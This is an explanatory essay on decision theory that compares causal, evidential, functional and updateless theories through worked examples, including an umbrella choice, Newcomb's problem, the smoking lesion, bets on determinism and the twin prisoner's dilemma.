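# Which selves decide together: how decision theories draw the boundary of an agent and evaluate its options

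## Two questions every decision theory must answer

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. It draws on philosophy, economics, statistics and computer science, and most work in it begins from the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Economists also use this rule to predict what people will do, though the predictions are often inaccurate. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for choosing well, which real people can fall short of.

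The rule is easy to apply to most choices, but in a small group of strange problems, people who all accept it reach different answers. The rule doesn't specify who exactly is choosing, or what else to imagine changing when we imagine a different choice.

### An umbrella and a 30% chance of rain

A woman setting out on a long walk must decide whether to take her umbrella, and the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the same choice, with a higher chance of rain, to define the parts of a decision. The acts are her options, which are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. The states are the facts outside her control that affect how things turn out, here rain or no rain. An outcome is what she ends up with, which could be staying dry but encumbered, getting wet, or staying dry with her hands free. Her credence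 in a state is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. She trusts the forecast, so her credence in rain is 0.3. Utility is a number for how much she prefers an outcome, and the encyclopedia assigns 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry and encumbered, and 0 to being wet.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability given the act:

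EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

For the walker this comes to:

- take the umbrella: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5
- leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

So she leaves it. At the encyclopedia's own figure of 60%, leaving it is worth only 4, and she should take it. The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the three outcomes have utilities of 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, she ranks them the same way, but at 60% leaving it is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so she should leave it.

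Most of the trouble in decision theory comes from the subscript in P_A(o), the probability of an outcome *on the supposition that* the walker chooses act A. The sums above used 0.3 for rain in both lines. When she imagines leaving the umbrella behind, she changes only the effects of her act, such as free hands and possibly wet hair, and keeps the weather the same. The sums also assumed that one person was choosing, at one door, on one morning. She did not ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does left their umbrellas at home too, or if she did so on every such morning of her life. Neither assumption comes from the formula, though both seem too obvious to mention.

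### Which moments decide together

A person lives for decades but makes each decision at a particular time, with particular information. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a mathematical study of when an agent would leave her later selves unmodified, defines an agent-moment as an agent at the moment of a single decision, and an agent over time as a collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity. The walker at breakfast, the walker at her front door and the walker two miles out under a black cloud are three agent-moments.

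Grouping these selves is usually harmless because they are so similar. The forum post *You’re Not One “You”* argues that it is still only a convenience, because earlier selves, later selves and selves in situations that never came about are not inherently obliged to judge a choice alike, or even to want the same things. The walker at breakfast may be glad that she will carry the umbrella all day, while the walker at mile two, with the sun out, may want to leave it on a bench. In the hard problems of decision theory, the selves' interests conflict much more, and what is good for one is very bad for another.

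The scope of a decision is the set of agent-moments whose choices vary together when someone evaluates an option. The narrowest scope contains only the agent at this moment. A wider one adds exact copies of the agent who face the same choice, and a still wider one adds selves who would have existed if a coin had landed the other way. In the *Embedded Agency* series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. They say that whether one robot's choice controls both bodies or only its own depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

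### What else changes with the choice

A decision theory's supposition rule determines what else to imagine different when one imagines an option chosen. English has two ways of supposing, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates with the sentences "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." Almost everybody accepts the first, since Kennedy certainly died of gunshot wounds, but the second requires a backup assassin. In the first, we treat the supposition as news and adjust our other beliefs to fit it. In the second, we go back to the point where Oswald acts, change his act, and work out what would have happened next.

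The second kind of supposition is a counterfactual, a claim about how things would have gone if something had been different, such as "had she left the umbrella, she would have got wet". *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives a method for the causal version. It uses one equation for each variable, with the variable's causes on the right-hand side. To imagine a different act, we delete the equation that normally determines the act, substitute the imagined act wherever the act variable appears in the other equations, and solve again. Rain keeps its value because the umbrella is not in the equation for rain.

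Treating an option as news and treating it as a counterfactual can lead to opposite choices. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a sensible person who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill from a table, but not both. If you heard that she took the $1, you would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby pays $1,000 for $1 bills. If you instead suppose counterfactually that she took the $1, and keep the rest of the scene as it is, she is just $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, because they are used to compare options and nobody has to believe them. A theory therefore needs a justification for the scenarios it uses that goes beyond what the agent believes.

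### Looking at the sky first

The walker could also look out of the window before she decides. Updating on an observation means revising one's credences in response to it. Suppose a black cloud raises her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.8, and a clear sky lowers it to 0.05. She sees a black cloud on one such morning in three and a clear sky on the others, so her updated credences average out to the original 0.3. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make, such as "take the umbrella under a black cloud, leave it under a clear sky". She has four policies, because she can take or leave the umbrella under each of the two skies.

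| Policy | Worth under a black cloud | Worth under a clear sky | Worth before she looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave it | 2 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Take it under cloud, leave it under clear sky | 5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Leave it under cloud, take it under clear sky | 2 | 5 | 4 |

She can open the curtains, update on what she sees and then compare her two acts, which is called updateful evaluation. Alternatively, she can compare all four policies while the curtains are still closed, using the credences she has then, and later do whatever the best policy assigns to the sky she sees. This is updateless evaluation, and philosophers call its standpoint *ex ante*, meaning from before the observation. Both methods lead her to the third policy.

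The two methods agree because what she would do under a clear sky doesn't affect what happens under a black one. More generally, Demski and colleagues state that an updateless agent behaves just like an updateful one as long as her response to one observation has a negligible effect on how well she does after the others and on how likely each observation is. Nearly every ordinary decision meets that condition. If somebody paid the walker on clear mornings according to what she would have done under a black sky, the two methods could recommend different actions.

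### Five families of answers

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, which may be "elsewhere and elsewhen" (*When to take one box, when to take two*, 2026). Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she chooses the response that is best by the credences she held before she observed anything. The remaining family of theories builds on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign increasingly accurate probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. These theories allow an agent to be unsure how her own calculations will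 come out.

These theories differ in scope and in supposition rule. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate two choices that the theories' names combine, which are how to suppose an option and whether to update on what the agent has observed. An option can be supposed as news, as a physical intervention, or as a change in what a computation outputs. Each of these can be used with or without updating, which gives six theories, one of which had, as far as they knew, never been published.

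They also ask whether an agent chooses only for herself, here and now, or for all agents like her in similar situations. They argue that this seems to make no difference for an evidential reasoner, because evidence about what she decides is already evidence about what agents like her decide. It matters a great deal, however, for a reasoner who uses counterfactuals. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) gives an example. People submit strategies to a common pool, and some of them care about everybody's total winnings. One could model such a participant as taking the other altruists' submissions as given and picking her best reply. The paper's functional decision theorist instead asks what participants like her should submit, and treats the whole group's submissions as a single variable. Both approaches favour conditional altruism in that game, so the difference in scope doesn't change the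 broad conclusion, though in other cases it can.

A complete theory of one act also doesn't settle how much of a series of acts to evaluate together. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extended CDT and EDT to an agent who acts, observes and acts again. They found one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT.

### Why the problems contain predictors and copies

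Most of the famous cases involve a being who forecasts the agent's choice almost perfectly, or a duplicate of the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* rightly insists that a viable theory should work for actual problems with no such fantastic elements. But the theories agree on most actual problems, so those problems cannot help anyone choose between them. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice whenever the only events that correlate with the agent's act are those it causes. Predictors and copies create correlation without causation, in cases simple enough for anyone to calculate the results.

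The umbrella can show this with one change. Replace the rain with garden sprinklers along the path. Last night a forecaster who is right 90% of the time switched them on if she predicted that the walker would leave her umbrella at home, and left them off otherwise. The walker's credence that they are on is 0.3. If she holds that figure fixed while she imagines each act, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 and taking it is worth 5, as before. If she lets the sprinklers vary with her choice, leaving it means a 90% chance of a soaking and is worth only 1. Utilities and credences are the same in both calculations, and the advice reverses. (There is a further wrinkle. As she grows surer that she will leave the umbrella, the 0.3 itself ought to rise, and an agent who keeps revising it can find that her best option keeps changing.)

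Elections raise the question of scope without any forecaster. Arbital describes one that Kang loses to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. If a Kang supporter who stayed at home imagines adding only her own vote, Kang still loses by 612. If 614 people stayed at home for the same reasons, and she imagines all of them voting, Kang wins. Real voters are not exact copies of one another, so it is hard to say how many of them she should include in her calculation. With exact copies, that difficulty disappears and only the dispute about scope remains. Exact copies are less exotic for software, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, since other agents can duplicate or inspect a program's source code.

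### Fair problems

Anyone can invent a problem that makes a given theory look bad. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They would do well if a mind reader paid people for following that theory, but this is no reason to adopt it. Decision theorists who compare theories by their results therefore usually add a fairness condition, which says that what the agent gets may depend on what she chooses, or would choose, but not on how she thinks. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish agents for walking east, since an agent can walk some other way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++. Their formal version of the condition requires that any two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility.

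Whether the predictor problems meet this condition is disputed. The philosophers Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis argued that such problems punish rational people for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the decision she foresees, not to how anyone reaches it. They are right that the problems meet the condition as stated, but they acknowledge that it also admits problems rigged against a particular agent. For example, a problem could punish everybody who acts as a copy of one agent does. The penalty depends only on behaviour, yet the original agent can never escape it, while agents who follow other theories might. Nobody has a principled way to turn such a problem into an equally hard one for a rival theory.

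Fairness also leaves open how to measure a theory's performance. Sjölander complains that writers on both sides say their theory gets the predictor cases right without defining what counts as performing well. *You’re Not One “You”* objects more pointedly that average winnings calculated before a coin toss measure success from the standpoint of the self who has not yet seen the coin, and that the theories disagree about whether her standpoint should govern the later selves. A larger average payoff in a fair problem is therefore a point in a theory's favor, but it cannot settle the argument alone.

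The five families disagree about a series of problems that starts, roughly, with a single act by a single person. The next problems involve copies who choose at the same time, a driver who cannot tell which junction he has reached, and a traveller whose later self must pay for an earlier rescue. Then a stranger asks people to pay because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way. The last problem replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent has not yet calculated.

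## What one act changes in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem involves one person making one choice, so at first there is little dispute about who is deciding. Decision theories disagree about what else to imagine being different when we imagine that person choosing differently. Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969. A woman enters a room where she can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000, and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she came in, a predictor examined her and forecast what she would do. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he forecast that she would take both. She knows all of this, including how often he is right, and nobody can now change what the boxes contain.

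Nozick reported that people split almost evenly over what she should do, and that many on each side thought the other was just being silly.

### The two calculations

Sjölander writes EDT as the rule of choosing the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the act is a. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. For an EDT agent the options are worth:

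- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At 90% accuracy that makes $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The two are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, so an EDT agent takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005. The predictor barely has to beat a coin toss. (The threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the transparent box held a tenth as much as the full opaque box, he would need to be right more than 55% of the time.)

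CDT is the rule of choosing the act that maximises E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility the agent would get under an intervention that set her act to a, cutting the links into the act and leaving the links out of it. In Newcomb's problem, something about the woman, such as her character or her habits of reasoning, influences both her choice and the forecast. Once we cut the link from her character to her choice, changing the choice tells us nothing about the forecast. If p is her credence that the million is in the box, the options are worth:

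- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

R doesn't appear in either line, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whether the predictor is right 60% or 99.99% of the time. Her credence p ought to fall as she becomes surer that she will take both boxes, but the gap is $1,000 whatever p is.

One option dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever she sees, she hopes you will take both boxes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a similar argument about deferring to a better-informed self. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whatever it was. You already know this about yourself, so you should take both now.

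One-boxers traditionally ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", because most people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 and most who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million. The two-boxer answers that his opaque box was already empty when he chose, so taking it alone would have left him with nothing.

EDT doesn't favour taking one box in every problem with a predictor, because an EDT agent uses all her evidence, including what she knows about herself. *When to take one box, when to take two*, by the statistician Radford Neal, makes this point with a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger. A game-show oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have been scoffing at people who take one box. She can therefore work out before choosing that Cassandra expects her to take both boxes and that her opaque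 box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so an EDT agent in her place takes both. For the theories to conflict, the agent must have no private knowledge that makes the predictor's record irrelevant to her.

### Smoking when smoking is harmless

The smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but no predictor. In this fictional world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Statisticians call this confounding. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

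Some invented numbers show how the theories differ. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The risk of cancer is 60% with the lesion and 10% without it. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

Four in five smokers have the lesion, so a smoker's risk of cancer is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Only one in five non-smokers has it, and their risk is 20%. Conditioning on the act therefore gives:

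- smoke: 10 − 50 = −40
- abstain: −20

To calculate the causal values, we cut the link from the lesion to smoking. Susan's credence that she has the lesion then stays at one half whatever she is imagined doing, and her risk of cancer stays at 35%:

- smoke: 10 − 35 = −25
- abstain: −35

On this simple calculation, an EDT agent abstains and a CDT agent smokes. Nearly everybody thinks Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees. If she abstains, she gives up a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. For this reason, philosophers have long used the case as an argument against EDT.

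### The urge that gives the news first

Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice whether she wants to. Once she knows that she does, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

Suppose we add the urge to the example, and 90% of people with the lesion feel it, as do 10% of people without the lesion. Whether or not they have the lesion, seven in eight people with the urge smoke, and one in eight people without the urge do. These figures produce the same smoking rates as before. Susan feels the urge, so her credence that she has the lesion rises to 0.9 and her risk of cancer to 55%. But among people with the urge, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often. Smoking is now worth 10 − 55 = −45 to her and abstaining −55, so an EDT agent smokes.

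The tickle defence works as long as the lesion acts through Susan's desires or beliefs and she is sufficiently aware of them. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, accepts that it gives the right answer, but adds that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a case that could distinguish EDT from CDT.

Neal imagines a world in which everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless yet correlated with cancer. Interviewers find no difference between the desires of smokers and abstainers, so the lesion can only influence how people reason from their desires to a choice. Perhaps it makes them more likely to think as causal decision theorists do. In that world there is no tickle, and Susan learns which kind of reasoner she is by deciding.

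Ahmed calls such a lesion absurd because it would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation, and for those people EDT and CDT agree. This is a fair objection to a realistic lesion, but Neal can stipulate that everyone has heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, objected that a common cause can't change which decision rule a rational person follows. Neal answers that people evidently make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades despite careful thought.

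Neal's lesion is contrived, but Newcomb's problem already has the feature he needs, which is that people who choose differently do so because they reason differently. Everyone who faces the boxes wants money and believes the same things about the predictor, and none of them can tell from an urge beforehand what they will choose. So the tickle defence rescues EDT from most medical examples but helps it much less in Newcomb's problem, where its defenders have to argue that taking one box is right.

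### What a causal counterfactual holds fixed

The early causal theorists did not use interventions. They relied on counterfactuals, and for these Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had an account based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. "If she had taken one box, she would have got a million" is true if she gets a million in the nearest worlds where she takes one box, meaning those most like the actual world. Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper, then gave the value of an act as

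U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

where V(O) is the value of an outcome and the box-arrow stands for "if A were chosen, O would result".

The values of her options depend on which worlds count as near. In Lewis's account, the nearest worlds share our history until shortly before the act. A small change then leads to a different act, and events follow the usual laws from there. The forecast comes before that change, so the contents of the box are the same whichever act she imagines, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This account rules out what philosophers call backtracking, which is reasoning from an act to its past. An example is the argument that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would have been there.

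The formula can fail when the outcome depends on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that wins $1 if a coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you might lose $99 and you might lose $100, but perhaps neither is what *would* happen. Both counterfactuals are then false, so the sum is zero and the formula makes this terrible bet permissible. Lewis solved this problem by letting the counterfactuals specify chances. His agent divides her credence among hypotheses about what the chances would be under each act, and averages each act's value over them. Brian Skyrms used hypotheses about the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and Howard Sobel and James Joyce allowed even the chances to be indeterminate. Gallow shows that all these versions give the same values under a few common assumptions.

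Kment raises doubt about whether CDT is a theory about causes, using a case in which an act causes something that would have happened anyway. You and Mary each have a button, and if either of you presses yours today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. The first press disconnects the other button. Yours disappears at 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards. If you press, your act causes the improvement. If you don't, Mary's does. The world improves either way, and you don't care who is responsible, so pressing is no better than not pressing. Yet a rule to choose the act with the best effects, taken literally, would require you to press.

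In 2023 Brian Hedden argued that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. Gallow replies that counterfactual decision theory is the most popular *version* of causal decision theory, and that the founders said so. Joyce wrote that evaluating an act means asking what would happen if one did it. Skyrms distrusted ordinary counterfactuals, but even he accepted the restatement of his theory in terms of counterfactuals he had defined himself. The formula Hedden prefers is the one above, from Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper.

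Gallow seems right about the history, which makes much of the dispute with Hedden a dispute about a name. But the case of the two buttons matters for how to read CDT. "The act whose effects have the highest expected value" has to mean the act after which things would go best, whether or not the act causes them to go well. Causal theorists still differ over which counterfactuals to use. Lewis used the ordinary English ones, while Skyrms stipulated that his always hold fixed whatever the agent doesn't influence, as interventions do. All of these approaches leave the forecast unchanged and lead to taking both boxes.

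### Bets on the past and on the laws

If the world is deterministic, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time settle everything that happens at every other time. Imagining a different act then means changing either the past, all the way back, or the laws. Lewis kept the past and allowed a small miracle, in which something small happens differently just before the act and breaks one of the actual world's laws.

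Ahmed devised bets that use this choice to argue against CDT, and Kment gives their payoffs. You can raise your arm or keep it down. Either way, you are betting on the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, makes it impossible for you to raise your arm now.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
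| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Suppose you are certain of determinism. If you raise your arm, the proposition must be false, and you lose $1. If you keep it down, the proposition must be true, and you win $1. But the proposition is about yesterday, which a CDT agent who follows Lewis holds fixed. If her credence in the proposition is q, she values raising her arm at 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1 and keeping it down at q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. She therefore raises her arm, whatever q is, and loses a dollar she could have foreseen losing. Kment compares this to betting that you are not making that very bet. Ahmed's original version requires only high confidence in determinism, so the problem remains even if nobody is certain of it.

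In a second case you must affirm or deny a deterministic law that you are confident is true, and you care only about saying something true. You should obviously affirm it. Suppose the law is true and you are going to affirm it. If you had denied it instead, with the same past, the law would have been broken, so your denial would also have been true. Lewis's method therefore never ranks affirming above denying.

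Some philosophers, including Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr, hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. This gives the right answer in both cases. Kment responds with a bet that has the same payoffs as the first but is about the proposition that the laws and the state the universe was *actually* in yesterday together make it impossible for you to raise your arm. If you hold the laws fixed, you must treat this proposition as independent of your act, so you raise your arm and lose. Each method therefore gives the wrong answer when the bet is about what that method holds fixed.

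Kment's own principle is to hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. You should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts, even though it may not be. He derives a mixture of EDT and CDT from this principle. You should evaluate your options as an EDT agent would on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your act, and as a CDT agent would on the assumption that they don't. Your overall evaluation is an average of the two, with weights that depend on how likely you think each assumption is.

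The mixture handles the arm bets well, but it has drawbacks in Newcomb's problem. Kment agrees with orthodox CDT about some types of Newcomb case and disagrees about others, so he has to restrict the principle that you should never choose a dominated option. His view also makes the right choice depend on what the agent believes about physics. Two women could face the same boxes and the same predictor, with the same record, and one might have reason to think like an EDT agent just because she believes in determinism. That is hard to accept, though the arm bets do seem to show that such a belief can matter.

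### A predictor who could exist

Neal (August 2026) argues that anyone with enough money and few scruples could build a version of Newcomb's problem today, though many philosophers have dismissed the problem as science fiction. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, blood pressure or brain volume, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. To get reliable data, he has to deceive an initial group into thinking that his predictions already work.

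In one of Neal's examples there are two categories of people. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box, and the smaller contains 20%, of whom 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make these rates equal by forecasting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. He is then right about 77% of both groups, which is far above 0.5005. People who don't know which category they are in, and have no other relevant information, should accept that the 77% applies to them.

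There has been one experiment of roughly this kind. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had studied their earlier answers and predicted their choice, and that its predictions had been very accurate so far. The program didn't exist. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% took one box. Afterward, the experimenters found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the earlier answers. Neal notes that they chose the rule using the same 40 people, which overstates its accuracy.

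Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor works like this. To weaken the intuition for one-boxing, he first describes an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what most people would do. You know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but not which. An EDT agent who thinks she is typical takes one box, because her choice is evidence about what the majority does. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, and either way two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't argue that their choice makes people richer.

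A one-boxer can answer that this version leaves out the fact that impressed her, which is that one-boxers end up richer in the standard problem. In the example with two categories, they average $770,000 and two-boxers average $231,000. But within each category, two-boxers find the million as often as one-boxers and also collect the extra $1,000. Everybody's box is full in the smaller category, and in the larger one the predictor fills 13.9% of boxes at random, regardless of what each person then chooses. One-boxers do better overall because 73% of them belong to the smaller category, compared with 11% of two-boxers. Similarly, non-smokers are healthier because fewer of them have the lesion.

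Ahmed replies to arguments of this form that the woman's choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until she learns her category. She faces different decision problems before and after she learns it, so she can consistently take one box in the first and both in the second. Anyone who insists that she must choose before she learns it as she would if she were informed is assuming that only causes matter, which EDT denies.

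The reply is consistent, but it commits an EDT agent to odd behaviour. Suppose someone offers to tell her for free which category she is in, and accepting the offer is no evidence about the answer. If she accepts, she will take both boxes whatever she hears, so her expected payoff before hearing it is about $312,000, compared with $770,000 if she refuses and takes one box. She would therefore pay more than $450,000 to avoid learning a fact that was settled before she arrived. (Neal instead objects that an EDT agent would pay to learn whether she had the lesion in his example, which can happen with some payoffs but not with these.) Neal's argument is therefore the stronger one for predictors who rely on categories.

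### A predictor who runs a copy of you

Neal doubts that categories could ever produce an accuracy like 99.99%. A stray memory or a pencil lead that breaks mid-calculation might tip a woman's choice, and a predictor could catch this only by following her thoughts in detail. The predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her deliberating in a simulated room, which Neal thinks is probably beyond any technology. But he also assumes functionalism about consciousness, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulation would be conscious, and the woman looking at the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the simulation.

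This changes the causal calculation, because the simulated woman's choice does cause something. It determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. Suppose that she cares about the real woman's winnings, and that her credence in being the simulation is one half. If she is real, taking one box instead of both costs $1,000. If she is simulated, it gains the real woman $1,000,000. The expected gain is

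½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

and so a CDT agent takes one box. An EDT agent does too. She values the difference at 999,000 × R, because she also counts what her choice indicates about the other woman's. The CDT agent still evaluates the choice of a single agent-moment, and she takes one box only because she is unsure which agent-moment she is. An FDT agent would get there without that uncertainty, by supposing that the same computation changes its output in both places.

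The result doesn't depend much on her self-locating credence being one half. Taking one box is better as long as her credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. She also doesn't need to care about the real woman as much as about herself. At even odds, she only has to value a dollar for the real woman at more than a tenth of a cent for herself. If she doesn't care about the real woman at all, only the case in which she is real matters, and a CDT agent takes both boxes again. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in somebody who can't rule out that she *is* the real woman.

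Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best plan for all four women is then to take one box with probability 0.99983, each using her own random draw. An occasional choice of both boxes rarely changes the prediction, and the real woman's expected winnings rise to $1,000,000.08. Neal thinks the extra eight cents refutes the idea that the real and simulated women are one person who must always choose alike. Their acts can indeed usefully differ, but all four still follow the same plan, so someone who treats them as making one decision could choose that plan too.

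The more serious objection is that CDT's answer now depends on whether the predictor's simulation is conscious. Neal accepts this. If the simulation had no experiences, he says, the woman would know that she wasn't the simulation, and she should treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes. But the forecast would be just as accurate, and the money would be the same. He also concedes that the simulated woman may not be in Newcomb's problem, since she chooses before anybody fills the boxes. And he claims only that near-perfect prediction of human beings requires simulation. People can sometimes prove what a short computer program will output without running it, and if a predictor did this, the program would have no reason to wonder whether it was the copy. Neal sets artificial participants aside as a different problem. A program that followed CDT and knew how the predictor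 worked would take both boxes, and would almost certainly find the opaque one empty.

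## Identical copies in the prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, a woman plays against a forecast of herself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she plays against another agent exactly like her, who is choosing at the same time and for the same reasons. The two copies sit in separate but identical rooms and can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other is her copy, and each cares only about her own payoff:

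| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting adds 1 to her payoff whatever her twin does, and a cooperating twin adds 2 whatever she does. The payoffs therefore work like those of Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and either 2 or nothing in the opaque one. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. But the twin version has no predictor, so it is harder to object that someone is rewarding irrational people.

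### Why a CDT agent defects and an EDT agent cooperates

Let q be the woman's credence that her twin will cooperate. A CDT agent holds q fixed, because nothing she does can affect the other room. Her options are worth:

- cooperate: 2q
- defect: 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1, though both would have got 2 by cooperating. A CDT agent can foresee this. Once she is sure that both will defect, q is 0, so she values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1. She rejects cooperation because she imagines cooperating while her twin defects, which she knows won't happen.

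A CDT agent took one box when she thought she might be the predictor's simulation, but uncertainty about which copy she is doesn't lead her to cooperate here, because defecting gains her 1 either way. Cooperating would lose her 1 and gain her twin 2. She would therefore cooperate if she valued a unit for her twin at more than half a unit for herself, but the problem stipulates that she is selfish.

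An EDT agent lets her credence about the twin vary with her choice. Let m be the probability that her twin chooses as she does, and suppose it is the same whichever act she considers. Then the options are worth:

- cooperate: 2m
- defect: m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m

Cooperating is better when 4m is more than 3, so an EDT agent cooperates whenever m is above 3/4. For exact copies in identical rooms, m is 1, and the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. When m is 90%, she expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. When m is 60%, she expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so she defects.

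Two players can often make the same choice without m being high in the sense relevant to an EDT agent's decision. Suppose 95% of people cooperate, each independently of everyone else. Two strangers then make the same choice 90.5% of the time, but an EDT agent defects against a stranger because the stranger is 95% likely to cooperate whatever she does. An EDT agent compares the probability that the other player cooperates given that she cooperates with the same probability given that she defects. With these payoffs, she cooperates only if the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half.

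### Choosing the output of a procedure

An FDT agent also cooperates with her twin, but not because cooperating would be good news. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she notices that she and her twin are both following this same course of reasoning, and asks how it should end. She decides to cooperate because she gets 2 if the reasoning leads them both to cooperate, and only 1 if it leads them both to defect.

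This argument relies on what they call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If you see 7336 on one, you can be fairly sure the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. The dependence doesn't require a common cause. Calculators on Earth probably share some history, but humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could each have discovered arithmetic and built a calculator.

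Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. But suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. The one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one. An FDT agent ignores correlations like this one. It also ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision.

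Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory with the kind of graph that causal theorists use, in which the nodes are variables and the arrows show what depends on what. Let P be the agent's credences, G her graph, x what she has observed and V the utility she ends up with. The expression do(…) marks an intervention of the kind CDT already uses. The two theories select these acts:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

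FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the second line, the expression on the left is the act the agent is working out. On the right, the same expression names a variable in her own model, which stands for the output of the procedure she is running. She can have a variable for that output without knowing its value, just as she can write down a sum before adding it up.

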